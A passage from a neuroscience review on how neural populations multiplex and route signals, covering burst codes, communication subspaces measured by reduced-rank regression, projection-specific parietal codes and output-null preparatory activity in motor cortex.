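The paper's proposed position readers would add up the output of only a few ganglion cells, while its synchrony detectors would need input from many. This is plausible because other studies have found that some neurons in the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the retina and the cortex, combine input from a few ganglion cells and others from many. But the paper's own recordings did not extend beyond the retina. Also, because all spikes from a ganglion cell look alike, a position reader that samples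 only a few cells might respond to a distant change as if an object were nearby. To avoid this, it would need some way to discount spikes that occur across the whole population.

The drug strychnine could help to test the proposal. It blocks one kind of inhibitory transmission, and it abolished responses to distant bars but left responses to nearby ones mostly intact. If the proposal is right, applying strychnine to the retina should largely silence the coincidence detectors in the brain while the position readers continue to respond.

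### Bursts

A burst is a rapid series of two or more spikes. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, can produce bursts when two inputs coincide. In the large pyramidal cells of the cortex's deeper layers, signals from earlier stages of processing arrive mostly near the cell body, where they trigger single spikes. Signals from later stages arrive at the far end of a long dendrite and can turn a single spike into a burst if they arrive at about the same time as the spike.

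Naud and Sprekeler (2018), in *Sparse bursts optimize information transmission in a multiplexed neural code*, suggest that a population of these cells can send both signals on. They count each single spike and each burst as one event. If E is the number of events per second, F is the fraction of events that are bursts, and n is the number of extra spikes in each burst, the firing rate is

A = E(1 + nF)

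The event rate, E, depends mainly on input near the cell body, and the burst fraction, F, depends mainly on input to the dendrite.

Suppose each burst contains three spikes, so n is 2. A cell with 10 events a second, 10% of them bursts, fires 12 spikes a second. If the input near the cell body then falls while the input to the dendrite rises, the cell might produce 8 events a second, 25% of them bursts, which is still 12 spikes a second. A reader that only counted spikes would miss both changes. Counting only bursts would not separate the two inputs either, because the burst rate, EF, depends on both.

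In a simulation of 4,000 neurons, Naud and Sprekeler varied the two inputs while keeping the firing rate nearly constant. The event rate followed the input near the cell body, and the burst fraction followed the input to the dendrite. They also measured how much each quantity varied with one input compared with the other. The best ratio was above 1,000 for the event rate and above 250 for the burst fraction, but below 10 for the firing rate and below 5 for the burst rate.

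A downstream reader needs input from many cells to track fast changes in the burst fraction. If 100 cells each produce 10 events a second, only about 10 events occur in 10 milliseconds. With a burst fraction of 10%, more than a third of these periods would contain no bursts. Even in a simulation with 80,000 cells, the burst fraction did not capture the fastest changes in the dendritic input, although the event rate followed changes in the other input at up to 100 Hz.

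In Naud and Sprekeler's proposal, target cells separate the signals through short-term plasticity, in which the strength of a synapse (a connection between neurons) changes over a series of spikes. At a depressing synapse, the first spike uses up much of the available transmitter, so later spikes in a burst have little effect and the target receives something close to the event rate. At a facilitating synapse, each spike increases the transmitter that the next one releases, so a burst has more effect than the same number of isolated spikes. To extract the burst fraction, the target must also correct for the event rate, which it can do with inhibition from another neuron. *Optimizing interneuron circuits for compartment-specific feedback inhibition* describes a simulated circuit of inhibitory neurons that recovers both inputs from the spikes of pyramidal cells.

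The code breaks down if either input is very strong, because that input can then trigger bursts by itself. It is also sensitive to the baseline dendritic input. In *Self-organization of a doubly asynchronous irregular network state for spikes and bursts*, Vercruysse, Naud and Sprekeler (2021) increased a constant dendritic input to simulated neurons. At about 175 picoamperes, the neurons switched abruptly from producing single spikes to producing only bursts. Random fluctuations in the input made the transition more gradual. But a change in baseline input can still destroy the signal carried by the burst fraction, which has little room to vary when almost none or almost all events are bursts.

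Vercruysse and colleagues addressed this problem by letting inhibitory synapses on the dendrite adjust their strength, w, according to

Δw = η × pre × (bursts − ρ₀)

Here η is the learning rate, pre is the activity of the inhibitory neuron, bursts is the target cell's recent burst activity and ρ₀ is a target level for it. Inhibition strengthens when burst activity is above ρ₀ and weakens when it is below. This made the code more robust in simulations. However, inhibition adjusts in the same way to a shift in the baseline and to a signal that stays constant for a long time, so it would gradually cancel both.

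Real bursts may carry more information than this scheme uses. In *Multiplexed Spike Coding and Adaptation in the Thalamus*, Mease and colleagues (2017) found that neurons in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, encode fast fluctuations in their input in the precise timing of spikes within a burst, and slow ones in the burst's size and when it occurs. A strongly depressing synapse would lose much of the fast signal because it mainly transmits the first spike.

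### One axon with different synapses

The same axon can form both depressing and facilitating synapses. Markram, Wang and Tsodyks (1998), in *Differential signaling via the same axon of neocortical pyramidal neurons*, recorded from three or four neurons at a time. When a pyramidal cell fired rapidly, its connection to another pyramidal cell weakened, while its connection to an interneuron (a cell that acts mainly on its neighbours, usually by inhibiting them) strengthened. Even among targets of the same class, connections differed in strength, position on the dendrites, and how quickly they depressed and recovered.

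As a result, one cell can receive mainly changes in the firing rate while another receives its sustained level. A depressing synapse cannot keep releasing transmitter faster than it replaces it. Suppose it replaces 5 units a second, and the axon fires at a steady 20 spikes a second, which is fast enough to use all of this. Each spike then releases a quarter of a unit. If the rate doubles to 40 spikes a second, the first few spikes still release nearly a quarter of a unit each, so the target's input rises to nearly 10 units a second. Soon each spike releases only an eighth of a unit, and the input falls back to 5. The target gets a strong signal when the rate rises, but its input is almost the same at a steady 40 as at a steady 20. At a facilitating synapse, the effect of each spike grows while the high rate continues, at least until transmitter runs short.

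Here the weight of a spike depends on the spikes before it, whereas a linear readout gives each neuron a fixed weight. This dependence lets the two targets receive different signals, but it also causes crosstalk. A depressing synapse that has not recovered from a burst transmits the next single spike weakly. A reader that relies on such a synapse for the event rate will therefore underestimate that rate after a series of bursts.

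Markram, Wang and Tsodyks recorded both the sending cell and its targets, so they observed biological readers responding differently to the same spikes. They did not show that the readers extract separate signals from natural activity, or that behaviour depends on the difference. Harvey and colleagues, Lankarany and colleagues and the retinal study recorded the sending neurons and inferred what a reader could do with their signals, while Naud and Sprekeler simulated both senders and readers. The bird brainstem is still a stronger case than any of these, because silencing one target of the auditory nerve there disrupts the use of spike timing.

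### Alternating between signals

In *Evidence for time division multiplexing of multiple simultaneous items*, Caruso, Mohl and colleagues proposed that neurons alternate between signals when two stimuli compete for the same cells. They studied the inferior colliculus, a midbrain area involved in hearing, and an area of the visual cortex that responds to faces.

The average response can't reveal whether neurons alternate. Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes in 200 milliseconds for one object and 4 for another. When both objects are present, it might fire 12 spikes on half of the presentations and 4 on the rest, for an average of 8. Firing about 8 spikes every time would give the same average, so the researchers have to look at how spike counts vary from one presentation to the next.

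*Coordinated multiplexing of information about separate objects in visual cortex* compared these two possibilities with two others, in which a neuron responds to the same object every time or fires at a rate outside the range that the objects produce individually. Alternation best explained the responses of 33% of V1 neurons when two striped patches appeared side by side, and 2% when the stripes overlapped to form a single plaid. These percentages include only cases in which the best explanation was at least twice as probable as any other. By similar criteria, the figures in Caruso and colleagues' data were 38% for the face area and 67% for the inferior colliculus.

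The number of objects may not fully explain the difference in V1. The side-by-side patches were smaller than the overlapping ones, and the monkeys were attending to a third patch elsewhere, whereas with the overlapping stripes they only had to keep their eyes still.

Neurons that alternate between two objects might all signal the same object at once, or different neurons might signal different objects. Among pairs of V1 neurons that showed the clearest signs of alternation, the median correlation across presentations was 0.49 for pairs that preferred the same object and −0.14 for pairs that preferred different objects. We would expect a positive correlation in the first group and a negative one in the second if neurons tended to switch to the same object together. But the correlations are far from perfect, so some neurons could still signal one object while others signal the other on a given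 presentation.

Alternation differs from the claims about rate, synchrony and bursts because it does not require readers to take different signals from the same spikes. All of a neuron's targets can receive the same signal about the left-hand patch while the neuron responds to it, and then the same signal about the other patch when the neuron switches. To use both signals, a reader would need some way to tell which patch the current spikes were about.

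Whether an experimenter can detect alternation depends on how fast it is. If a neuron switches between objects several times within 200 milliseconds, its total spike count will be close to 8 on every presentation, so an experimenter couldn't use the count alone to distinguish alternation from a response that combines both objects throughout.

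## Do sensory and parietal areas send different signals to different targets?

Tracing axons shows which areas are connected, but not which components of one area's activity affect another. To study this, experimenters record many neurons in both areas at once and measure which changes in the first accompany changes in the second. *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019) used this approach in macaque V1 and V2. It found that V2 activity was related to only a few dimensions of V1 activity, which it called a communication subspace.

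The doctoral thesis *Inter-area communication in the brain* (Semedo, 2018) describes the experiment. Three anaesthetised macaques viewed drifting stripes at eight orientations, each shown 400 times. An array of 96 electrodes recorded from V1, and movable electrodes recorded from the layers of V2 that receive input from V1. The researchers counted spikes in steps of 100 milliseconds.

V1 and V2 both respond to stripes, so their activity would rise and fall together even if no axon connected them. The researchers therefore subtracted each neuron's average response to the stimulus and analysed the fluctuations that remained. When they shuffled the trials, pairing V1 activity from one presentation with V2 activity from another, V1 no longer predicted V2.

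### Reduced-rank regression

Suppose three V1 neurons, a, b and c, drive three V2 neurons. The first V2 neuron adds the rates of a and b, the second adds b and c, and the third adds a, twice b, and c. The third neuron's input always equals the sum of the other two inputs, so V2 receives only two independent signals. If a and c each rise by one spike and b falls by one, no V2 neuron's input changes. V1 therefore has two dimensions that predict V2 activity and one "private" dimension, which is output-null for V2.

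An experimenter doesn't know the weights and has to estimate them from noisy recordings. Reduced-rank regression estimates them while limiting how many independent sums they can form. Young, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal–Prefrontal Communication Subspaces Align with Behavioral and Network Patterns*, set out the procedure. It starts from the model

Y = XB + E

Each row of X holds the source neurons' spike counts in one time step, and the matching row of Y holds the target neurons' counts. B contains one weight for each pair of source and target neurons, and E is the part of the target's activity that these weights do not predict. Ordinary regression finds the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible:

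B_full = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

Noise gives B_full nearly as many independent sums as the numbers of neurons allow, even if the true weights form only two. The next step is therefore to restrict its rank. The predictions XB_full vary more in some directions than in others. If the columns of V_m are the m directions in which they vary most, then

B_m = B_full V_m V_mᵀ

has a rank of at most m. The experimenter computes B_m for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and tests each version on data held back from the fit. The estimated number of predictive dimensions is the smallest m whose performance lies within one standard error of the full model's. In the example with three V1 neurons, m = 1 would predict worse than the full model, while m = 2 would do as well.

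In *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, Wu and Pillow (2026) compare this method with principal components analysis, which finds the dimensions in which a population varies most. In V1, principal components analysis would pick out the largest fluctuations whether or not V2 varied with them.

### Two dimensions from V1 to V2

Semedo's analysis used source populations of 64 to 135 V1 neurons and target populations of 15 to 31 V2 neurons. For comparison, Semedo set aside as many V1 neurons as there were V2 targets, with similar firing rates, and predicted their activity from the remaining V1 neurons. The table gives averages over 40 data sets, one for each orientation in each of five recording sessions.

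| Measure, from Semedo | V1 predicting V2 | V1 predicting other V1 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between a source neuron and a target neuron | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Share of the target's fluctuations predicted | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Predictive dimensions | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Dimensions of the target's own shared fluctuations | 5.0 | 3.7 |

V1 activity predicted the V1 target and V2 about equally well, but predicting V2 took fewer dimensions. A target whose neurons all did the same thing would need only one predictive dimension, but simpler activity can't explain this result because V2's activity had more dimensions than the V1 target's. The V1 target shared about as many dimensions with neighbouring V1 neurons as its own activity allowed, whereas V2 shared fewer than half of its five with V1.

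Other checks supported the result. Removing the three V2 neurons that V1 predicted best left the number of dimensions at 2.2, so the dimensions did not each belong to a single unusual neuron. The difference remained, at 2.6 dimensions against 4.0, in sessions where the V1 and V2 neurons responded to closely matching parts of the visual field. The largest fluctuations in V1 were not the ones that best predicted V2, so V1 activity can change a lot with little change in V2. The animals were anaesthetised, but Semedo also found low-dimensional interactions between V1 and V4, a later visual area, in alert monkeys.

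The difference between the two targets is more certain than the number of dimensions found for either one. With 100 presentations instead of 400, the analysis found an average of one dimension for each target, and both the counts and the gap grew as Semedo added data. V1 activity also left about 85% of V2's fluctuations unexplained, which could be due to incomplete sampling. In simulations without any noise in the target, 100 recorded neurons predicted 19% of its activity when the source population had 1,000 neurons, and 11% when it had 5,000. A larger recording might therefore reveal more dimensions that V2 receives. Semedo's term "private" means only that the analysis found no relation between a dimension and V2.

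### Why prediction differs from transmission

Two areas can fluctuate together because something else influences both. If a change in the depth of anaesthesia made many neurons in V1 and V2 fire more, V1's total activity would predict V2's. The regression would count this as a predictive dimension even if the relation didn't depend on any direct connections between the two areas.

*Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* partly answers this objection. It analyses recordings of 111 V1 and 37 V2 neurons, and argues that other areas are unlikely to influence V2 strongly because V1 provides about 95% of its inputs. But a fluctuation from elsewhere could reach V2 through V1 neurons that the electrodes missed. V1 would then be driving V2, as the study assumes, but the fitted weights might be assigned to the wrong neurons.

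According to the Simons Foundation's *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another* (2019), no specific subset of V1 neurons drives V2. Regression alone cannot establish this, because a V1 neuron with no axon to V2 can still receive a large weight if its activity fluctuates together with that of neurons that do project there. Weights spread over many neurons therefore do not show that the connections are equally widespread.

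V2 also sends axons back to V1. Semedo found that V1's fluctuations tended to lead V2's soon after the stripes appeared, but V2's tended to lead later in the presentation and when the screen was blank. The main analysis covered a full second of each presentation, so V2 may affect V1 along some of its predictive dimensions. *Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* replaces "communication subspace" with the more neutral "additive interaction subspace" for analyses that compare the two areas at the same moment.

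Behaviour can create shared fluctuations too. Young and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of rats in a maze, and found that the rats' behaviour was more closely aligned with dimensions shared by the two regions than with activity in either alone. This suggests the shared dimensions matter for the task. However, running speed affected both the structure of the shared subspace and how well it predicted activity, and movement may alter both regions without either signalling to the other.

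The regression can also miss a signal that one area sends. Suppose a V2 neuron fires more whenever some component of V1 activity moves away from its usual level in either direction. If the component moves up and down equally often, its correlation with the V2 neuron is zero, so a weighted sum predicts nothing, even though the neuron depends entirely on that component. Semedo reduced this problem by analysing each orientation separately, because fluctuations around the response to one stimulus are fairly small, and most curves are nearly straight over a small range. In simulations, the regression recovered the correct number of dimensions even when the relation between the populations was nonlinear. But a straight line still fails for the V2 neuron above, because its response curve is flat at the component's usual level.

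Gozel and Doiron (2024), in *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, found another way that linear measures can fail. They simulated a sender network that projects to a receiver network, each with excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Extending the reach of the inhibitory connections in either network made that network generate its own large patterns of activity. When the sender generated the patterns, they spread to the receiver, and the average correlation between a sender neuron and a receiver neuron was 0.085. When the receiver generated them, the average correlation was only 0.006, although the connections from the sender had not changed.

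Poor linear prediction can therefore come from the target's own dynamics. Gozel and Doiron found that these dynamics can make the relation between the networks nonlinear, or can become chaotic, so that slightly different inputs lead to very different activity. If V2 generates some of its five dimensions internally, a V1 dimension that seems private might still affect V2 in a way the regression cannot detect.

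### From one target to several

The communication subspace between V1 and V2 shows that an area may receive only part of another area's activity, but because V2 is a single target, it does not show that different areas receive different parts. Byron Yu, who co-authored the V1–V2 study, suggested to the Simons Foundation that each downstream area might have its own subspace. A region that carries information about both colour and movement could then send the colour information to one area and the movement information to another.

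Semedo's recordings are consistent with this. The dimensions of V1 activity that best predicted other V1 neurons were not aligned with those that predicted V2. V2 neurons that responded to a different part of the visual field also had a different relation to V1 activity, which is less surprising because neurons at different positions in the visual map receive input from different V1 neurons.

MacDowell, Libby and colleagues (2023) studied many more areas at once in *Multiplexed Subspaces Route Neural Activity Across Brain-wide Networks*. They recorded from eight regions of the mouse brain with electrodes while imaging calcium, which rises in active neurons, across the cortex. Different dimensions of a region's activity were related to activity in different networks of regions, and one region could interact with several networks at the same time.

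The alignment of a region's activity with a network's dimension predicted how activity then spread between regions. Suppose one network follows activity along direction A and another follows it along direction B, at right angles to A. If a population's activity changes by 10 units at 30 degrees to A, the component along A is about 8.7 and the component along B is 5. If a change of the same size lies at 60 degrees to A, the two values swap. The balance between the networks can therefore shift while the synapses and the overall amount of activity stay the same.

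MacDowell and colleagues describe the networks as independent yet overlapping. Two networks can overlap by sharing regions, even if each depends on a different component of the source region's activity. In their summary of the study, Young and colleagues say that the subspaces themselves often overlapped. If so, activity meant for one network could cause crosstalk in another.

This is the most direct evidence so far that one region's activity relates differently to several targets. But it is correlational, so a change in arousal could explain it by both aligning the region's activity with a network's dimension and changing activity elsewhere. A causal test would push a region's activity along one dimension and measure whether only the corresponding network responded.

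Identifying a subspace also doesn't show what information its signals carry. The V1–V2 analysis removed the average response to the stimulus, so it identified dimensions from fluctuations unrelated to what the monkey saw. Semedo later found that these dimensions captured a substantial part of the variation the stimuli produced, which suggests they also carry visual information. An experimenter would have to relate each target's dimensions to several features of the stimulus to learn whether two targets receive information about different things.

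### Does attention change the subspace?

If areas communicate through subspaces, attention could affect the signals a target receives by changing which dimensions the areas share or by strengthening activity in the dimensions they already share. Adam Kohn, who also worked on the V1–V2 study, told the Simons Foundation that changing activity within a subspace would presumably be faster than changing synapses.

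Srinath, Ruff and Cohen (2021), in *Attention improves information flow between neuronal populations without changing the communication subspace*, tested these possibilities in two monkeys. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the superior colliculus. The monkeys watched two patches of moving stripes and looked towards whichever changed direction. A cue indicated which patch was more likely to change. The monkeys detected 76.5% of medium-difficulty changes at the cued position and 51.8% at the uncued position.

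The recorded neurons in MT and the colliculus responded to one of the two positions. Srinath and colleagues analysed presentations before the change, when the stimuli were identical and only the monkey's attention differed. MT activity predicted fluctuations in the colliculus better when the monkey attended to the position the neurons responded to. Attention did not change the number of dimensions the two areas shared. In an example session, two or three dimensions of MT activity were enough for the prediction, wherever the monkey attended. Attention also improved predictions of single MT neurons' activity from groups of V1 neurons.

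The dimensions can change even if their number stays constant. A plane that tilts within a three-dimensional space still has two dimensions, but the activity within it then comes from different combinations of neurons. To rule this out, an experimenter can fit the weights with attention in one place and test whether they predict as well as newly fitted weights when attention is in the other.

The phrase "information flow" also implies a direction, which the measurements do not establish. Attention improved predictions of MT activity from collicular activity and vice versa. Stronger signals from MT to the colliculus could produce this result, but so could stronger signals from the colliculus to MT or a shared input that varies more during attention.

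Attention or context might also act earlier, by changing which neurons in the source area respond strongly. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* models this in the auditory and prefrontal cortex of rats. In the model, signals about the context alter the sensitivity of neurons in the auditory cortex, which affects what information passes to the prefrontal cortex through a low-rank connection. Because the researchers built this connection in by hand, the model shows that this kind of selection can work but gives little evidence that rats' brains have such a connection.

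### What a circuit theory predicts

*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (Pal, Rawat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism that makes more specific predictions. The model connects V1 and V2 in both directions, and also connects neurons within each area. Each area performs divisive normalization, which divides a neuron's response by the combined activity of its neighbours. As in the V1–V2 experiment, "communication" means that a weighted sum of activity in one area predicts activity in another.

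In Pal and colleagues' model, as in the recordings, V1 shares fewer dimensions with V2 than V1 neurons share with one another. Normalization helps keep this number low by suppressing weakly driven neurons, which then add little to the fluctuations that the areas share. Removing normalization increases the number of shared dimensions. By contrast, Clark and Beiran (2024), in *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, assume low-rank connections between regions. If Pal and colleagues are right, a small communication subspace may reflect computations within each area as well as the connections between areas.

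The theory predicts that stronger feedback from V2 to V1 should improve prediction between the areas and weaken prediction within V1, without changing the number of shared dimensions. Stronger sensory input to V1 should weaken both kinds of prediction. Altering feedback and sensory input separately would therefore be a clear test of the theory.

The model simplifies feedback in a way that may help explain why the number of dimensions stays the same. If W is the matrix of weights from V1 to V2, the feedback weights are its transpose, Wᵀ. Multiplying V2's activity by Wᵀ gives a combination of the rows of W, so the feedback initially changes V1 only within V2's output-potent dimensions. Stronger feedback mainly amplifies components that V2 already receives. Real feedback connections may not mirror the forward ones so closely.

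The attention experiment fits the first part of the prediction, since attention improved prediction between areas without changing the number of dimensions. The evidence on prediction within areas is less clear. Srinath and colleagues show an example session in which attention reduced correlations within both MT and the colliculus, but they conclude that these changes do not explain the improvement between areas. Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how populations interact. In the V1–V2 recordings, the average correlation was 0.07 for both targets, although the number of shared dimensions differed. And the theory concerns V1 and V2, whose connections differ from those between MT and the colliculus.

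Pal and colleagues also connect communication subspaces with coherence, which measures how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together at a given frequency. Some neuroscientists think coherence makes communication possible, while others see it as a by-product. In the model, at the frequencies where V1 and V2 are most coherent, activity in each area best predicts activity in the other, and the two areas share the fewest dimensions. Both effects come from the same fluctuations, so finding them together in the brain would not show that coherence causes communication.

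Pal and colleagues also applied the theory to three areas, with V1 connected to both V4 and V5 (another name for MT). The relative strength of feedback from V4 and V5 determined how strongly V1's activity was related to each. A target could therefore affect its own coupling with V1 by sending stronger signals back. An experimenter who recorded only the fluctuations might mistake this for a change in what V1 sends forward.

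### Parietal neurons sorted by target

Another approach is to compare neurons that project to a particular target with those that project elsewhere. Safaai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized structure of neural population codes in parietal cortex outputs*, did this in mouse posterior parietal cortex. They identified the neurons by retrograde labelling, in which axon endings in a target area take up a marker that travels back to the cell body. They imaged calcium in these neurons while the mice performed a task in which the correct choice depended on whether a stimulus matched an earlier one.

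The parietal cortex widely distributed signals about sensory stimuli, the mouse's choice and its movement. Neurons that projected to the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area, carried more sensory information than the other outputs, but the outputs did not divide neatly into sensory, choice and movement channels. A target may still not use all the signals it receives.

Neurons that projected to the same area also had more strongly correlated activity than other neurons. Some of these correlations reduced the information in the population and others increased it, with an overall gain. For example, suppose a stimulus changes each of two neurons' activity by one unit, and each neuron has a noise variance of one. If the noise is independent, a reader that combines them optimally has a squared signal of 4 and a noise variance of 2, a ratio of 2. If the noise has a correlation of 0.3 and both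 neurons prefer the same stimulus, the reader adds their activity and the ratio falls to about 1.5. If they prefer opposite stimuli, the reader subtracts one from the other and the ratio rises to about 2.9. A population with equal numbers of both kinds of pair would gain from the correlations.

Valente and colleagues found that noise correlations in the parietal cortex reduced stimulus information overall. This does not necessarily conflict with the result from Safaai and colleagues, who found the beneficial structure only among neurons that projected to the same target. The structure was absent from the surrounding neurons whose targets were unknown, so an analysis that pooled all the neurons could miss it.

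The structure was also present only when the mice chose correctly. This suggests that the organisation of an output helps the animal to use it, much as Valente and colleagues concluded about correlations in general. But a lapse in attention might disrupt the correlations and separately cause the mouse to make a mistake. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to alter the correlations without changing the average activity of each neuron.

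Differences between outputs are not enough to show that two targets take different signals from the same activity pattern. Suppose 50 parietal neurons project only to the anterior cingulate cortex and another 50 project only to a second area. If we write the activity of all 100 as one vector, each target has a weight of zero for the 50 neurons that do not reach it. The two targets' weights are then orthogonal simply because each target receives input from different cells, not because the same cells carry two signals.

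Labelling from one target also does not show where else a neuron projects. The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* notes that individual neurons, as well as neighbouring ones, can send output to several regions in parallel. A cell labelled from the anterior cingulate cortex may therefore also project to a second target. If many parietal cells do this, the two targets share part of their input and might extract different signals from it.

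To test this, experimenters could label the neurons projecting to each target with a different colour and record the neurons that carry both colours. They would also need to record both targets at the same time and find a change in the shared neurons' activity that affects one target but not the other. If they produced the change themselves, for example by stimulating selected neurons with light, they could also rule out common input as the explanation.

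## How does motor cortex change its activity without moving the muscles?

Motor cortex becomes active well before the movement it helps produce. In a delayed-reach task, a monkey sees a target but must keep its hand still until a go signal. While it waits, many neurons in the primary motor cortex (M1) and the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) change their firing rates according to the direction of the coming reach. Both areas send axons to the spinal cord, which drives the muscles, yet muscle activity hardly changes.

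Single neurons in motor cortex often prefer one reach direction during preparation and another during movement. This conflicts with an assumption that *Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) describes as common, that preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity that produces movement and falls below the threshold for moving the muscles. If that were true, a neuron that fires most before a rightward reach should also fire most during that reach.

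Inhibitory neurons might instead act as a gate that stops preparatory activity from leaving the cortex. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* found no such gate among the recorded neurons, although gating neurons could be rare or hard to record.

### Preparation that cancels out

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Cortical activity in the null space* that motor cortex can prepare a movement without a gate if the changes in its activity cancel out at the muscles. In linear algebra terms, preparatory activity lies in dimensions that are output-null for the muscles.

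Suppose a muscle's input is the sum of two neurons' firing rates, and both neurons fire at 20 spikes a second at rest. The rates might change to 30 and 10 when the monkey prepares to reach right, and to 10 and 30 when it prepares to reach left. Each neuron's rate changes by half, but the muscle's input stays at 40. If the rates then become 30 and 25, the input rises to 55 and the muscle contracts.

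Kaufman and colleagues recorded from primary motor cortex (M1) and dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) while monkeys prepared and made straight and curved reaches. They treated muscle activity as a weighted sum of neural activity. Changes in neural activity along "potent" dimensions alter this sum, while changes along "null" dimensions cancel out. While the monkeys held still, the changes in motor cortical activity cancelled out in these sums. PMd activity also seemed to cancel out in its effect on M1, which largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in PMd.

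One way to measure how far preparation avoids the potent dimensions is to divide the activity in the null dimensions by the activity in the potent ones. The result has to be judged against the number of dimensions of each kind. With 97 null dimensions and 3 potent ones, activity spread evenly over all 100 would give a ratio of about 32. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* tested a ratio of this kind on a simulated network and found that it overestimated the share of null dimensions. More familiar measures did worse, because changing the share of null dimensions had no systematic effect on average firing rates, correlations between pairs of neurons or the average strength of the connections.

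The division into null and potent dimensions also depends on weights that the experimenter has to estimate. Muscle activity provides the most information about these weights during movement, when the muscles are most active. But the spinal cord might respond differently to cortical input while the animal holds still, which would make the estimated weights wrong for the period of interest. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* used a measurement closer to the downstream reader. In mice that responded by licking, it defined the movement dimensions by their similarity to activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking.

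Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, objected that the proposal appears to contradict some earlier results. He called the threshold account the standard explanation, but described the proposal as novel and "potentially paradigm-shifting".

### Separate dimensions for preparing and moving

Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found that preparatory and movement activity share almost no dimensions. Most models of motor cortex had assumed that the two share many, which is possible even if preparatory activity avoids the potent dimensions that drive the muscles.

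The researchers recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another, in M1 and the adjacent part of PMd. The monkeys reached to one of eight targets after a delay of up to a second. The researchers compared neural activity in two 300-millisecond windows, one for preparation that started 150 milliseconds after the target appeared and one for movement that started 50 milliseconds before the hand moved.

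How similarly two neurons responded to the eight targets during preparation barely predicted how similarly they responded during movement. The correlations between pairs of neurons during preparation accounted for only 11% of the variance in their correlations during movement for the first monkey, and 9% for the second. Most neurons were active in both periods, so the change did not come from one set of neurons falling silent and another becoming active.

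Elsayed and colleagues then found the ten dimensions in which activity varied most during preparation, and the ten in which it varied most during movement. To measure the overlap, they calculated

alignment index = (preparatory variance captured by the movement dimensions) / (preparatory variance captured by the preparatory dimensions)

The index is 1 if the two sets of dimensions coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. It was close to zero in both monkeys. Two random sets of ten dimensions among 127 would also give a low index, about 0.08, if activity varied equally in every direction. But real activity is concentrated in fewer dimensions, which makes overlap more likely, so the researchers estimated chance by drawing random sets of dimensions from the space the activity occupied. The monkeys' index was lower than this chance level, and also lower than in four existing models of motor cortex.

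This finding is stronger than that of Kaufman and colleagues. If preparatory activity is orthogonal to all the dimensions that movement activity uses, it must also be orthogonal to the few that drive the muscles. The reverse doesn't follow, because preparatory activity could be orthogonal to those few and still share other dimensions with movement activity.

The two sets of dimensions are separate, but the activity in them is related. Two preparatory dimensions captured about 70% of the preparatory variance, and four movement dimensions captured a similar share of the movement variance. A weighted sum of activity in the preparatory dimensions before the go signal predicted activity in the movement dimensions 100 milliseconds after the hand began to move, accounting for 95% of the variance in one monkey and 97% in the other.

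Elsayed and colleagues built a simple model of how this could work. Target information sets the activity in two preparatory dimensions. Just before movement, a switch briefly lets this activity pass into two other dimensions, where it starts a rotating pattern. The preparatory activity determines the size and starting point of the rotation, and so which movement follows. Nothing gets through if the switch is on too briefly, and if it stays on too long, the preparatory activity keeps driving the movement activity instead of just starting it. The model does not show how real neurons could implement such a sudden switch.

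Motor cortex switches from preparation to movement, but its activity for each lies along different dimensions. A downstream reader with fixed weights can therefore respond to one and ignore the other without information about when the switch occurs. Neurons in the visual cortex that alternate between two objects also switch what they encode, but a reader has no obvious way to tell which object their current spikes represent.

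The preparatory pattern occurs even without an enforced wait. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared reaches after a go signal with reaches that monkeys started themselves and with rapid, almost automatic ones. All three showed the same sequence of preparatory and movement activity, although in the rapid reaches the preparatory activity came only a few tens of milliseconds before the movement activity. When monkeys chose when to move, preparatory activity was strongest just before the movement began, whereas activity that served to hold the arm still should have been weakening by then.

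### Corrections and learning

Gating is harder when a brain area is already controlling a movement. If a monkey sees mid-reach that its hand is off course, motor cortex has to process the new information while continuing to drive the muscles, and closing a gate would stop both.

Stavisky, Kao and colleagues (2017), in *Motor cortical visuomotor feedback activity is initially isolated from downstream targets*, studied how motor cortex responds to visual feedback in macaques. The response first appeared in output-null dimensions, where it did not affect the downstream targets. Activity in the output-potent dimensions then changed strongly as the monkeys made corrective movements. According to Stavisky and colleagues, motor cortex can isolate the initial response partly because it has so many null dimensions.

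The visual response does not seem to come from a separate set of neurons. *Rapid Online Corrections for Proprioceptive and Visual Perturbations Recruit Similar Circuits* found that rapid responses to visual feedback and to the felt position of the limb overlap strongly across M1 neurons. A reader that has to ignore one kind of feedback at first could not simply ignore those neurons without also losing the other kind.

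Null dimensions may also let premotor cortex revise a plan during learning. In *A Neural Population Mechanism for Rapid Learning*, Perich, Gallego and Miller (2018) recorded hundreds of neurons in PMd and M1 while monkeys adapted to disturbances of their reaches. They modelled M1 activity as a function of PMd activity and used the model to separate PMd's dimensions into null and potent dimensions for M1. Planning activity in the null dimensions changed as the monkeys adapted, while the relation between PMd's potent activity and M1 stayed the same.

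PMd activity that is null during planning, and so does not affect M1 at that time, can determine potent activity later if it shapes how PMd's own activity develops. Suppose M1 adds the rates of two PMd neurons. Before learning, the plan changes the rates by +5 and −5, and connections within PMd turn this into +8 and +2 when the movement begins. After learning, the plan changes the rates by +3 and −3, which become +5 and +1. M1's input stays the same during planning in both cases, but the later increase in its input falls from 10 to 6. Neither M1's weights nor the connections within PMd have to change, which could explain how animals adapt within a few attempts.

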